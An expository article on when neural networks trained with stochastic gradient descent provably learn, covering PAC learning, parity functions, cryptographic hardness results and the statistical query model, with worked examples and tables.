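# Provable learning by neural networks trained with stochastic gradient descent: initialisation, activation functions and numerical precision

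## What it means to prove that training succeeds

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training is the procedure that sets those numbers from examples. Practitioners judge training by measuring the network's error on examples that were not used to train it. Learning theorists look for a proof that covers a whole family of tasks and bounds the number of examples and the computing time. For networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, some theorems guarantee success on every task that any efficient algorithm can learn. Others prove that training fails on tasks that are easy to solve with introductory linear algebra. These theorems are consistent with one another because they make different assumptions about how the network is initialised, what its units compute and how accurately the computer evaluates gradients.

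### Networks and gradient steps

A feed-forward network is a directed graph without cycles. In the definition that Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, use, n input nodes hold the coordinates of the input x, one more node holds the constant 1, and every edge carries a real number, its weight. Each remaining node v takes the values o_u of the nodes that feed into it and computes

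o_v = σ( Σ_u w_uv · o_u ).

Here σ is the activation function, which maps numbers to numbers. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(a) = max(0, a). An older one is the threshold, which jumps from one value to another at zero. The value at one designated node is the network's output f_w(x), where w is the list of all the weights. The nodes are usually arranged in layers, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Training changes only w, not the graph or σ.

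A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. One such function is the square loss, which equals ½(f_w(x) − y)² on an example (x, y). The population loss, or risk, is the average loss over the distribution that produces the examples, and the empirical loss is the average over a particular training set. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. One step of SGD draws b fresh labelled examples (a mini-batch), averages their gradients to get g, and replaces w by w − γg for a small step size γ. Full-batch gradient descent instead uses the same m training examples at every step, so T steps use m examples in total, whereas T steps of SGD use Tb. Theorists also study an idealised form of gradient descent that follows the gradient of the population loss, which is the limit of SGD as the batch size grows.

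A single step can be worked out by hand for the small network f_w(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄, with all four weights at zero, and the example x = (−1, −1, +1, +1) with label y = −1. The output is 0 and the loss is 0.5. The gradient is (f_w(x) − y)·x = (−1, −1, +1, +1). A step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which changes the output on the same example to −0.4 and reduces the loss to 0.18. Computing the gradient of a deep network requires applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output backwards (backpropagation), but the update rule is the same.

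For this linear model the loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and a classical theorem guarantees that SGD brings the loss close to that minimum. Adding hidden layers makes the loss non-convex, so the theorem no longer applies. *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), therefore presents SGD for networks as a heuristic with no guarantee of success. Practitioners start from small random weights, tune the step sizes by trial and error, and keep whichever weights do best on held-out data.

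### What counts as learning

The usual criterion is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner is given a class of possible targets, meaning rules that might have produced the labels, but not the target itself or the distribution of the inputs. It receives m random labelled examples and outputs a predictor. It PAC-learns the class if, for every target in the class and every input distribution, the predictor has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition allows failure with probability up to δ because a random sample may be unrepresentative. When no rule in the class fits the labels perfectly, the "agnostic" version requires only that the predictor's error be within ε of the best rule's.

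Abbe, Kamath and colleagues use one parameter instead of two and require the average loss, over the draw of the examples and any random choices the method makes, to be at most ε. This changes little, because if the average loss is at most εδ, then by Markov's inequality the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ.

An efficient learner must also run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, 1/ε and 1/δ. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. The limit applies to prediction as well as training, since otherwise a method could just store the data during training and do all the work when asked for a label.

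Learning from a modest number of examples can still take an enormous amount of time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David consider all predictors that can be written as a C++ program of at most 1,000 bits. About (1000 + log(2/δ))/ε² examples are enough to identify a nearly optimal predictor, or on the order of a hundred thousand when ε = 0.1. But the obvious way to find it is to test every program on those examples, and there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs.

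How hard a class is to learn also depends on what the learner may output. Proper learning requires a predictor of the same form as the targets, while representation-independent learning accepts any accurate predictor. A standard example is the class of formulas that join three AND-clauses by OR, such as "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₃ and x₄) or (x₂ and not x₄)". Finding a good predictor of exactly this form is intractable under the standard assumption that RP (the class of problems that certain randomised algorithms solve quickly) differs from NP. The class is easy to learn if the learner may output a predictor of another form. Multiplying out the brackets turns any such formula into one long AND of three-term ORs, where each term is a variable or its negation. With n variables there are only (2n)³ possible triples of terms, so the learner can treat each triple as a new variable, begin with the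 AND of all of them, and remove every triple that is false on some positive example. The AND of the remaining triples is an accurate predictor, though in general it does not have the original three-clause form. Learning with SGD is representation-independent, because SGD outputs a network whatever form the target has.

The last choice is how accurate the learned function must be. Strong learning requires an arbitrarily small error, while weak learning requires only better accuracy than random guessing. Abbe and Sandon, in *On the universality of deep learning*, use an especially undemanding version called "typical-weak" learning. They fix the input distribution, draw the target at random from a distribution over functions, and require an average accuracy of ½ plus a constant that does not shrink as n grows. A method that learned 2% of the targets perfectly and guessed on the rest would reach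 51% and pass. Such a weak requirement makes impossibility results strong, because a method that fails to meet it for a random member of a class also fails to PAC-learn that class. Their positive theorem uses a much higher standard, under which SGD must match the accuracy of the best efficient algorithm, up to a vanishing loss.

### Three sources of error

The most natural recipe for learning is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): among all predictors in some family, here all settings of the weights of one network, take one with the smallest loss on the training examples. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the error of a trained predictor around this ideal. Write R for the population loss, f* for the best predictor of any kind, f_F for the best one in the family, f_n for the empirical minimiser and f̃ for what the training algorithm really returns. Then,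 on average over training sets,

R(f̃) − R(f*) = [R(f_F) − R(f*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_F)] + [R(f̃) − R(f_n)].

The three brackets are the approximation error (the family may contain no good predictor), the estimation error (the sample may not represent the distribution well) and the optimisation error (the algorithm may not find the minimiser).

Approximation is no obstacle for networks of polynomial size. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that a network of size proportional to T² can compute any function of n bits that a computer can evaluate in T steps. Each layer represents the computer's memory at one moment. Updating the memory from one moment to the next takes only AND, OR and NOT, each of which a single threshold unit can compute. For example, the AND of two ±1 inputs is the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1. Most Boolean functions need networks of exponential size, but no computer can evaluate those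 functions quickly, so no efficient learner could output them.

The number of examples that ERM needs to keep the estimation error small grows in proportion to the VC dimension of the family, which is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. For a network of threshold units with |E| edges, the VC dimension is at most of order |E| log |E|. If each weight occupies a fixed number of bits, as in a real computer, it is of order |E| for other activation functions too. A polynomial-size network therefore needs only polynomially many examples.

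That leaves optimisation, which Abbe and Sandon call the "third pillar" of statistical learning. In the convex problems that Bottou and Bousquet analysed, more steps reduce the optimisation error, and the main decision is when to stop. For networks, more steps may not help. Finding the weights with the smallest empirical loss is NP-hard even for a network with two hidden units, and even when some such network is guaranteed to label all the data correctly. A polynomial-time method for this problem would give one for every problem in NP, which hardly any computer scientist believes is possible.

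NP-hardness does not rule out learning by SGD, because it concerns the worst possible training set, whereas a learner faces random examples. It also concerns one fixed network, and the three-clause formulas above show how a larger family can turn an intractable search into an easy one. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues add that a modern network often has far more weights than training examples, so a great many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, but most of them predict new labels very badly. ERM does not specify which of these settings to use, whereas gradient descent from a particular start leads to one of them, and sometimes to one that predicts well. In such a case f̃ can be better than f_n, which makes the third bracket negative. What SGD can learn therefore has to be proved separately from what ERM can learn.

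### Parity functions

Much of the theory concerns the task of learning parity functions. The inputs are strings of n values, each +1 or −1, drawn uniformly at random. For a subset S of the positions, the parity function p_S(x) is the product of the coordinates x_i with i in S. Its value is −1 exactly when an odd number of those coordinates are −1. The target is known to be one of these 2ⁿ functions, and the task is to find out which. A parity is sparse if the size of S stays constant as n grows, and full if S contains every position.

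A learner that predicts using only part of a parity's hidden subset does no better than random guessing. Suppose n = 4 and the hidden subset is {1, 3, 4}, so that the label is x₁x₃x₄. A learner that has correctly identified positions 1 and 3 and predicts x₁x₃ is right on exactly half of the sixteen inputs, because x₄ is as often −1 as +1. Any two different parities also agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the error rate of a wrong guess does not show how close it is to the hidden subset.

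Algebra gets round this. Let s_i be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 if not. The label of an example is −1 precisely when the s_i at the positions where x_i = −1 add up to an odd number. Every labelled example is then a linear equation in the unknown s_i, with arithmetic modulo 2 (so that 1 + 1 = 0). Four examples are enough here, the first of them being the one from the gradient step above:

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) | Label | Equation modulo 2 |
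|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, +1, +1) | −1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| (+1, −1, −1, +1) | −1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| (+1, +1, −1, −1) | +1 | s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| (−1, −1, −1, +1) | +1 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Adding the first equation to the last cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, the first gives s₁ = 1 and the third gives s₄ = 1. The subset is {1, 3, 4}, and the learner predicts every label correctly.

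This is Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. With n unknowns, it takes on the order of n³ operations. It needs n independent equations, and the chance that n + k random examples fail to supply them is below 2⁻ᵏ, so n plus a small multiple of log n examples are usually enough. The algorithm can easily learn a parity over a hundred bits, even though there are about 10³⁰ candidate subsets.

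In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, the long version of their work, Abbe and Sandon (2020) report an experiment in which an ordinary network failed to learn parity. They generated images of 13 × 13 squares, colouring each square black with probability ½, and labelled each image by whether its number of black squares was even or odd. They then trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on 1,000 such images, using SGD from standard random initial weights. Within 80 passes through the data, the network fit the training images, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination would recover the rule from about 180 images. The experiment tested one architecture on one small training set, so it proves nothing about SGD in general, and Abbe and Sandon offer it as an illustration.

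### Who chooses first

Whether SGD can learn a function is a meaningful question only once it is clear who chooses what, and in which order. Any function that a computer can evaluate quickly can also be computed by a polynomial-size network. If the designer of the network knows the function in advance, the answer is trivially yes, because the designer can set the correct weights at initialisation and train for zero steps.

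Abbe and Sandon separate two ways of proving that training succeeds. In the first, the designer knows the class of targets and the input distribution, and chooses the graph, the activation function, the initial weights, the step size and the number of steps before the target is drawn at random. For parities on four bits, for example, the same initial weights must work for all sixteen subsets of the bits. The designer may use any initial weights, however artificial, that a polynomial-time procedure can produce and that do not depend on the target. This can be called the unknown-target question, and most of Abbe and Sandon's results answer it.

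In the other arrangement, the target is a single known function, but the designer must draw the initial weights independently at random instead of choosing them. This random-start question is closer to practice, where people start from random weights. The experiment with the black squares is an example, because its label is the full parity of 169 bits, a single function that a designer free to choose the initial weights could have built into them.

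For some classes, an answer to either the unknown-target question or the random-start question settles part of the other. Random initial weights treat all input positions alike. If SGD with a random start could learn the parity on one particular subset of fifty positions out of a hundred, then by relabelling the positions it could learn the parity on any other subset of fifty, including a randomly drawn one. So if no initialisation works for a random subset of that size, a random start cannot work for any given one. This argument does not apply to the full parity, because only one subset contains every position and relabelling gives no new target. The unknown-target question is therefore trivial for the full parity, while the random-start question stays open to debate.

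Both questions still leave room for the assumptions on which the theorems divide, and there are three of these to keep track of:

- **Initialisation.** The strongest positive theorem relies on emulation, a specially built network whose SGD updates carry out the steps of another learning algorithm, and independent random weights do not provide such a network.
- **Activation function.** Since σ enters every gradient, a proof may depend on a function with convenient flat stretches or exact values that the units in common use lack.
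- **Gradient precision.** A computer rounds each gradient entry to a grid of some spacing ρ, and when ρ is coarse relative to the batch size, the trace that a single example leaves in the average can vanish in the rounding.

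## Limits that bind every efficient learner

Some tasks cannot be learned by any polynomial-time algorithm. This limit applies to SGD under any choice of initialisation, activation function or gradient precision, provided the network has polynomial size and training takes polynomially many steps on an ordinary computer, because the whole procedure is then a polynomial-time algorithm. For a hardness theorem to apply to SGD, it must allow the learner to output any predictor, since SGD may train a much larger network than the one that produced the labels. Theorems about fitting one given network rule out much less.

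### Fitting a three-node network

Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with n binary inputs, two hidden threshold units connected to every input, and a threshold unit as output. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make the network label every example in a given list correctly. Their proof converts set splitting, a known NP-complete problem, into a training set. The task in set splitting is to divide n items into two groups so that no subset in a given collection falls entirely within one group.

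Take three items and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The training set then has six points:

- the origin (0, 0, 0), with a positive label;
- one point for each item, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with negative labels;
- one point for each subset, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), with positive labels.

Each hidden unit cuts the input space with a plane. Suppose for now that the output unit computes AND, so that an input is positive only if it lies above both planes. Splitting the items into {1, 3} and {2} solves the puzzle and gives the planes −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ = −½ and 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ = −½. The points for items 1 and 3 lie below the first plane, the point for item 2 lies below the second, and all the positive points lie above both.

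Conversely, any two planes that fit the data solve the puzzle. An item goes in group 1 if the first plane separates its point from the origin, and in group 2 otherwise. If some subset lay entirely in group 1, the point for that subset, which is the sum of its items' points, would lie even further beyond the first plane than they do. That point has a positive label, so no subset can lie entirely in group 1. The same argument, using the second plane, applies to group 2. Six extra points in three further dimensions rule out the other functions that the output unit could compute. A fast method of fitting the network would therefore solve every set-splitting puzzle quickly.

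DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, proved a similar result for three nodes with a continuous activation function. The exact degree of difficulty also depends on whether the weights are real numbers or bit strings, a distinction that Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) examine in *Why ReLU?*

All this concerns one fixed network, and Blum and Rivest found a case where a larger model avoids the difficulty. If the output unit is replaced with one that computes XOR, fitting the network is still NP-complete when the inputs may take three values. The XOR is true when u and v, the weighted sums in the two hidden units less their thresholds, have opposite signs, which means that −uv is positive. Since uv is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs, a single threshold unit can compute the same function if it also receives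 all products of two inputs. This unit needs on the order of n² inputs, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

No one knows whether a similar trick exists for AND. Tiegel (2026) notes in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* that nobody has found a polynomial-time learner for the AND of two threshold units on arbitrary inputs, even when the learner may output any predictor. There is also little evidence that no such learner exists.

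### Why pseudorandom functions are unlearnable

Daniely and Vardi (2021) explain in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* that when a learner may output any predictor, it is very difficult to use an NP-hard problem to prove that learning is hard. All known hardness results for such learners rely on cryptographic assumptions or on the assumed difficulty of random problem instances.

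The basic argument uses a family of pseudorandom functions. Each function f_s maps n bits to one bit and has a secret key s, also of n bits. Anyone who holds the key can compute f_s quickly. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish f_s, for a random s, from a function whose values are independent coin tosses, even if it can query any input. Suppose some efficient learner reached accuracy ½ + 1/nᶜ on these functions, for a constant c.

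1. Take a function g that is either f_s for a random key or a truly random function. Evaluate it at m random inputs and hand the learner these m labelled examples.
2. The learner returns a predictor h. Draw a fresh input x and check whether h(x) = g(x).
3. If g is truly random, g(x) is a new coin toss, and h is right with probability ½. (There is a tiny chance, at most m/2ⁿ, that x was among the examples.)
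4. If g is f_s, then h is right with probability at least ½ + 1/nᶜ.

The gap between the two success rates would distinguish f_s from a random function, which contradicts the definition, so the learner cannot exist. Because a polynomial-size network can compute each f_s, no efficient algorithm learns all polynomial-size networks. As with the short C++ programs, the obstacle is computation time. On the order of n examples are enough for any fixed accuracy, but the obvious search has 2ⁿ keys to try.

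Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, credit this conclusion to 1986 work by Goldreich and co-authors. It requires only that one-way functions exist, an assumption that almost all cryptography also needs. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert.

### Learning to decrypt

Polynomial-size networks are a very broad class, and Kearns and Valiant looked for simpler functions that are still hard to learn. They found them in public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. By encrypting her own messages, an eavesdropper can produce unlimited labelled examples of the decryption function, with ciphertexts as inputs and messages as labels. If she could learn the function from these examples, she could read other people's messages.

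The RSA system encrypts a number x as r = xᵉ modulo N, where N is the product of two secret primes. Whoever knows the primes can find an exponent d such that rᵈ = x modulo N. With N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the number 4 is encrypted as 31, and 31⁷ = 4 modulo 33. Kearns and Valiant took the last bit of x as the label. Predicting that bit even slightly better than chance would be enough to invert RSA.

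Including the powers r, r², r⁴, r⁸ and so on, modulo N, in each input simplifies decryption. It doesn't help an attacker, since anyone can compute these powers from r. The key holder then only has to multiply the powers whose exponents add up to the decryption exponent. If that exponent is 7, the product is r · r² · r⁴ = r⁷. A threshold network with a constant number of layers can do this multiplication, so constant-depth threshold networks of polynomial size cannot be learned efficiently if RSA is secure.

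### Noisy equations and lattices

Newer results rely on the difficulty of solving linear equations with errors. In learning parity with noise (LPN), the task is to find a secret string s of n bits from examples. Each example has a uniformly random input x from {0, 1}ⁿ and the label ⟨s, x⟩ + e modulo 2, where ⟨s, x⟩ is the sum of the products s_i x_i and the error e equals 1 with some probability η below ½. With η = 0 this is the parity problem that Gaussian elimination solves, but elimination adds equations together, which also adds their errors. If η = 0.1, the sum of 30 equations is correct with probability only about 50.06%. A later limit on SGD with ordinary networks also relies on LPN.

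Learning with errors (LWE) replaces bits with integers modulo a larger number q. The secret w and the inputs x are vectors of n such integers, and the label is ⟨w, x⟩ + e modulo q, where e is a small random error, typically drawn from a bell curve and rounded to an integer. In the usual decision version, the learner only has to tell whether the labels came from this rule or are uniformly random.

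Confidence that LWE is hard comes from lattice problems. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of n basis vectors. The shortest vector problem (SVP) is to approximate the length of the lattice's shortest non-zero vector, and the shortest independent vectors problem (SIVP) is to find n short, linearly independent vectors in it. Oded Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating SVP and SIVP on every lattice. This result is useful in learning theory, which needs problems that are hard on random examples and not just in the worst case.

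Klivans and Sherstov, in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, applied the decryption argument to Regev's cryptosystems. A halfspace is the set of inputs on which one threshold unit is active, so an intersection of k halfspaces is the AND of k threshold units. In the LWE-based system, a ciphertext is a pair (a, b) in which b is close to ⟨a, s⟩ if the message is 0 and close to ⟨a, s⟩ plus half the modulus if it is 1. The key holder subtracts ⟨a, s⟩ from b to tell which. An AND of polynomially many threshold units cannot decrypt from the ciphertext bits alone, because decryption contains parity as a special case. Klivans and Sherstov avoided this obstacle by adding products of pairs of bits to the input, which makes the input distribution rather artificial. They concluded that no efficient algorithm learns intersections of nᵋ halfspaces for any constant ε > 0.

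Tiegel lowered the number from nᵋ to anything that grows faster than log log n, under the stronger assumption that even quantum computers need exponential time for SVP and SIVP.

### Smaller networks and more natural inputs

In 2014 Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz introduced a way to prove that learning is hard using random logical constraints instead of a cryptosystem. A later version by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz assumes that no efficient algorithm can refute random K-SAT formulas, that is, certify that a long random list of OR-clauses has no solution. Daniely and Vardi report that this assumption rules out efficient learning of networks with one hidden layer on arbitrary bit-string inputs, once the number of hidden units grows faster than log n.

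Daniely and Vardi went further by assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator stretches n random seed bits into nˢ output bits, for a constant s > 1. It computes each output bit by applying a fixed rule P to k seed bits, where k is a constant and the bits' positions are random but public. They assume that for every s, some k and P make the output hard to tell from coin tosses.

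The proof treats each public list of positions as an input and the corresponding output bit as its label. If the seed begins 1, 0, 1, 1 and P were simply the XOR of three bits, the list (1, 2, 4) would have the label 0. The hidden seed determines the target function. A learner that trains on some of these pairs would break the generator, because it would predict the remaining labels well if they came from the generator but be wrong about half the time if they were random. A small network can compute the labels using an OR of at most 2ᵏ AND-clauses, one for each pattern of k bits on which P is true. Since k does not grow with n, the hardness applies even to networks with one hidden layer whose width grows with n, however slowly.

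All these inputs are strings of bits. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) gave evidence that the problem can remain hard even when the inputs follow a smooth distribution and the labels contain no noise. The argument starts from learning with rounding (LWR), a relative of LWE that hides the low-order part of ⟨w, x⟩ by rounding instead of adding a random error. With q = 16 and rounding to multiples of 4, for example, the values 7, 8 and 9 all become 8. The label is then an exact function of x that depends only on the integer ⟨w, x⟩, so one hidden layer of ReLU units can compute it.

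To cover Gaussian inputs, Chen and colleagues refined a conversion devised by Daniely and Vardi. In its simplest form, it takes an example (x, y) with x in {0, 1}ⁿ, draws n random magnitudes from a bell curve, and gives the i-th one a plus sign if x_i = 1 and a minus sign if x_i = 0. The resulting vector z has exactly the standard Gaussian distribution, and its signs encode x. A ReLU network cannot compute signs exactly, because its output is continuous, so the target network uses a steep ramp near zero. Another part of the network forces the output to zero whenever some coordinate of z falls on the ramp. Anyone can therefore work out the right label for z from z and y, without knowing the target, and can turn hard Boolean examples into Gaussian ones.

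The theorems differ in scope:

| Work | Assumed to be hard | Target networks | Inputs | What no efficient learner can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | Inverting RSA | Threshold networks of constant depth and polynomial size | Encoded ciphertexts | Accuracy slightly above ½ |
| Klivans and Sherstov | Approximating SVP or SIVP with a quantum computer | AND of nᵋ threshold units | Encoded ciphertexts | Accuracy slightly above ½ |
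| Daniely and Vardi | Breaking some local pseudorandom generator | One hidden layer of ReLU units, any growing width | A specially chosen distribution on bit strings | Arbitrarily small square loss |
| Daniely and Vardi | The same | Two hidden layers, nᵋ ReLU units, and a ReLU at the output | Uniform bits, or standard Gaussian | Arbitrarily small square loss |
| Chen and colleagues | LWR, even in quasi-polynomial time | Two hidden layers of ReLU units, polynomial size | Standard Gaussian | Square loss below some 1/poly(n) |

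The last row assumes that LWR is hard, which is less secure than assuming that LWE is hard. The hardness of LWR follows from that of LWE when the number of examples is small relative to q, but a learner may use any polynomial number of examples, and in that case it remains a conjecture. For one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness when the labels carry a little Gaussian noise, assuming that a continuous version of LWE is hard. Chen and colleagues had listed the noise-free case as open.

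### What remains possible

These theorems rule out an algorithm that learns every network in a class, but they do not show that any particular network is hard to learn. In an earlier paper, Daniely and Vardi proved hardness for one-hidden-layer networks whose weights come from certain natural random distributions, assuming that refuting random K-SAT is hard. Their result partly answers the objection that networks with a secret key in their weights never arise in practice. However, modest restrictions can make learning feasible. Chen, Klivans and Meka found an algorithm that learns ReLU networks of any depth on Gaussian inputs in time polynomial in the input dimension, provided that the units have no constant terms and the network's size and the target error are fixed.

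No theorem can guarantee that SGD succeeds on every small network. Abbe and colleagues point out that if SGD always found the weights with the smallest loss, it could learn every function computable in polynomial time, which is impossible if one-way functions exist. A positive theorem must therefore restrict the targets or the data distribution, or prove that SGD succeeds wherever some other efficient learner does.

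## Learning from averages: statistical queries and weak gradients

Gaussian elimination learns parities because it keeps individual examples and combines them exactly. A learner that can only measure averages over the data cannot do this. Gradient descent on the population loss is nearly such a learner, since every gradient is an average over examples. The statistical query (SQ) model formalises this restriction. Parities provably cannot be learned efficiently in this model, and the proof needs no cryptographic assumption.

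### The statistical query model

Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* to identify learners that can cope with wrong labels. The learner queries an oracle instead of seeing examples. Each query consists of a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ. The oracle returns a number within τ of E[q(x, y)], where E is the average over the input distribution and y is the correct label of x. The learner must succeed whichever number in that range the oracle returns. An efficient SQ learner makes polynomially many queries, can evaluate each q in polynomial time, and never needs a tolerance smaller than one over some polynomial.

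Anyone with labelled examples can imitate the oracle by averaging q over a sample. According to Reyzin's (2020) survey, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, a sample on the order of log(k/δ)/τ² examples for each of k queries is enough to keep every answer within the tolerance τ with probability 1 − δ. For a tolerance of 0.01, this is roughly 10,000 examples per query, times a logarithmic factor.

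Many familiar algorithms fit the model, including the earlier method of learning an AND by removing every variable that is false on some positive example. The SQ version uses queries to estimate how often each variable is false while the label is positive, and keeps the variables whose estimates are close to zero. It may keep a few extra variables, but these change the prediction on very few inputs.

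Label errors also do little harm. If noise flips each label with probability η, the average E[y·g(x)] shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η, which the learner can correct by dividing by that factor. Kearns proved that any class with an efficient SQ learner also has an efficient learner from noisy examples, for every noise rate below ½. Almost every class then known to be efficiently learnable had an SQ learner. The notable exception was parities, and learning them from noisy labels is the LPN problem.

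### Why one answer fits almost every parity

Let the inputs be uniform strings of n values ±1. Since the label is also ±1, any query splits into two parts:

q(x, y) = ½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] + y · ½[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)].

The first part does not involve the label, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute its average without the oracle. The second part has the form y·g(x), where g takes values between −1 and 1. Theorists call a query of this form correlational, because its answer is the correlation between g and the target. Correlational queries are therefore as powerful as general ones when the labels are ±1 and the learner knows the input distribution.

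The argument against parities now takes four steps.

1. Multiply two different parities p_S and p_T. The result is the parity on the positions that belong to exactly one of S and T, and its average is zero. Distinct parities are therefore uncorrelated.
2. Take any g. Its squared correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to E[g²], which is at most 1. This is Parseval's identity, a version of Pythagoras's theorem in which the parities are the perpendicular axes and the correlations are the coordinates of g.
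3. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation with g larger than τ in absolute value. For all the others, "zero" is a permitted answer.
4. Let the oracle answer zero every time. Each answer rules out at most 1/τ² parities, so after Q queries at least 2ⁿ − Q/τ² remain possible. Choosing later queries in the light of earlier answers does not help, because the answers are always the same.

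The learner's final predictor also takes values ±1, so by step 3 it has a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² parities. For the other parities, it is hardly better than guessing.

With n = 20 there are 1,048,576 parities. At a tolerance of 0.1, one answer rules out at most 100 of them, so the learner needs at least 10,486 queries to narrow the list down to one. Finer tolerances reduce the number of queries but make each query more expensive to answer from data:

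| Tolerance τ | Parities ruled out per answer, at most | Queries needed for n = 20, at least | Queries needed for n = 100, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,486 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 105 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

If the learner uses a fresh sample of about 1/τ² examples for each query, it needs at least a million examples in total in every row for n = 20. A computer can process that many, but Gaussian elimination needs only about 25. At n = 100, the task is infeasible at any tolerance.

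Kearns's original proof considers a fixed query and a parity drawn at random. If the query takes values 0 and 1, the variance of its correct answer is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺². By Chebyshev's inequality, the average answer is then within the tolerance of the correct one for nearly every parity, so the result holds for a random parity.

### The SQ dimension

Blum, Furst and colleagues extended this argument to other classes in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*. For a fixed input distribution, the SQ dimension of a class is the largest d for which the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d in absolute value. An SQ learner with tolerance τ needs at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries to find a predictor whose correlation with the target is at least τ. Szörényi (2009) simplified the proof in *Characterizing Statistical Query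 Learning*. In Reyzin's presentation of this simpler proof, the oracle answers zero as above, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality replaces Parseval's identity to allow for small correlations.

As a partial converse, a class of polynomial SQ dimension is weakly learnable. The learner takes a largest possible list of d nearly uncorrelated functions from the class and queries the target's correlation with each. At least one correlation must be about 1/d or more in magnitude, because otherwise adding the target would make a longer list. That function, or its negative, predicts the target slightly better than chance.

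The parities have a VC dimension of only n, so a learner needs few examples to identify one. But their SQ dimension is 2ⁿ, so an SQ learner needs a huge number of averages. Simpler-looking classes can also be hard for SQ learners if they contain enough parities. Reyzin notes that a decision tree with n − 1 nodes can compute the parity of any log n variables. The number of ways to choose these variables grows faster than any polynomial, so no efficient SQ learner exists for decision trees of size n either.

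### Gradients that barely depend on the target

For the square loss, the entry of the population gradient that belongs to weight w_i is

E[f_w(x) · ∂f_w(x)/∂w_i] − E[y · ∂f_w(x)/∂w_i].

Only the second term involves the label. Apart from its scale, it is a correlational query in which g is the derivative of the network's output.

The four-weight linear model from the introduction shows that averaging can remove information contained in a single example's gradient. With all weights at zero and the hidden parity x₁x₃x₄, one example produced the gradient (−1, −1, +1, +1), from which anyone who knew the label could recover the whole input. At the same weights, entry i of the population gradient is −E[y·x_i], which is zero for all four entries. The population gradient is zero for twelve of the sixteen parities on four bits, all except the four that depend on a single position.

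Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved a bound for any differentiable network. Let H be a finite set of uncorrelated targets with E[h²] ≤ 1 for each h in H, and fix the weights w. Draw a target at random from H and compute the population gradient. Its variance, meaning the average squared distance from its mean over H, is at most

G² / |H|,

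where G² is an upper bound on the average squared length of the vector of derivatives ∂f_w/∂w_i. The reason is the same as in step 2. For each weight, the squared correlations between the derivative and all the targets add up to at most the average square of the derivative. Dividing by |H| gives the average over targets, and adding up the weights gives the bound. It also holds for common classification losses when the labels are ±1.

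For parities, |H| = 2ⁿ. With n = 100 and G² equal to a million, the gradient typically differs from its mean by a vector of length about 10⁻¹². Detecting this difference by averaging would take on the order of 10²⁴ random examples. A deeper or wider network can increase G, but a network of practical size cannot increase it enough to offset a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

In an experiment in the same paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues drew a random subset of n bits and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units to predict the subset's parity, using the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification. The network was large enough to represent every parity. Its accuracy after a fixed number of iterations fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 it did no better than guessing within a reasonable training time. They point out that the difficulty comes from not knowing the subset. An earlier study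 had succeeded in learning the parity of all n bits with a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one bit at a time.

Like parities, targets of the form ψ(v·x) have this property, where ψ is a fixed periodic function and v is an unknown vector of norm r. The paper restates an earlier theorem of Shamir's showing that, for smooth input distributions such as Gaussians, the variance of the gradient shrinks exponentially as r and the input dimension grow.

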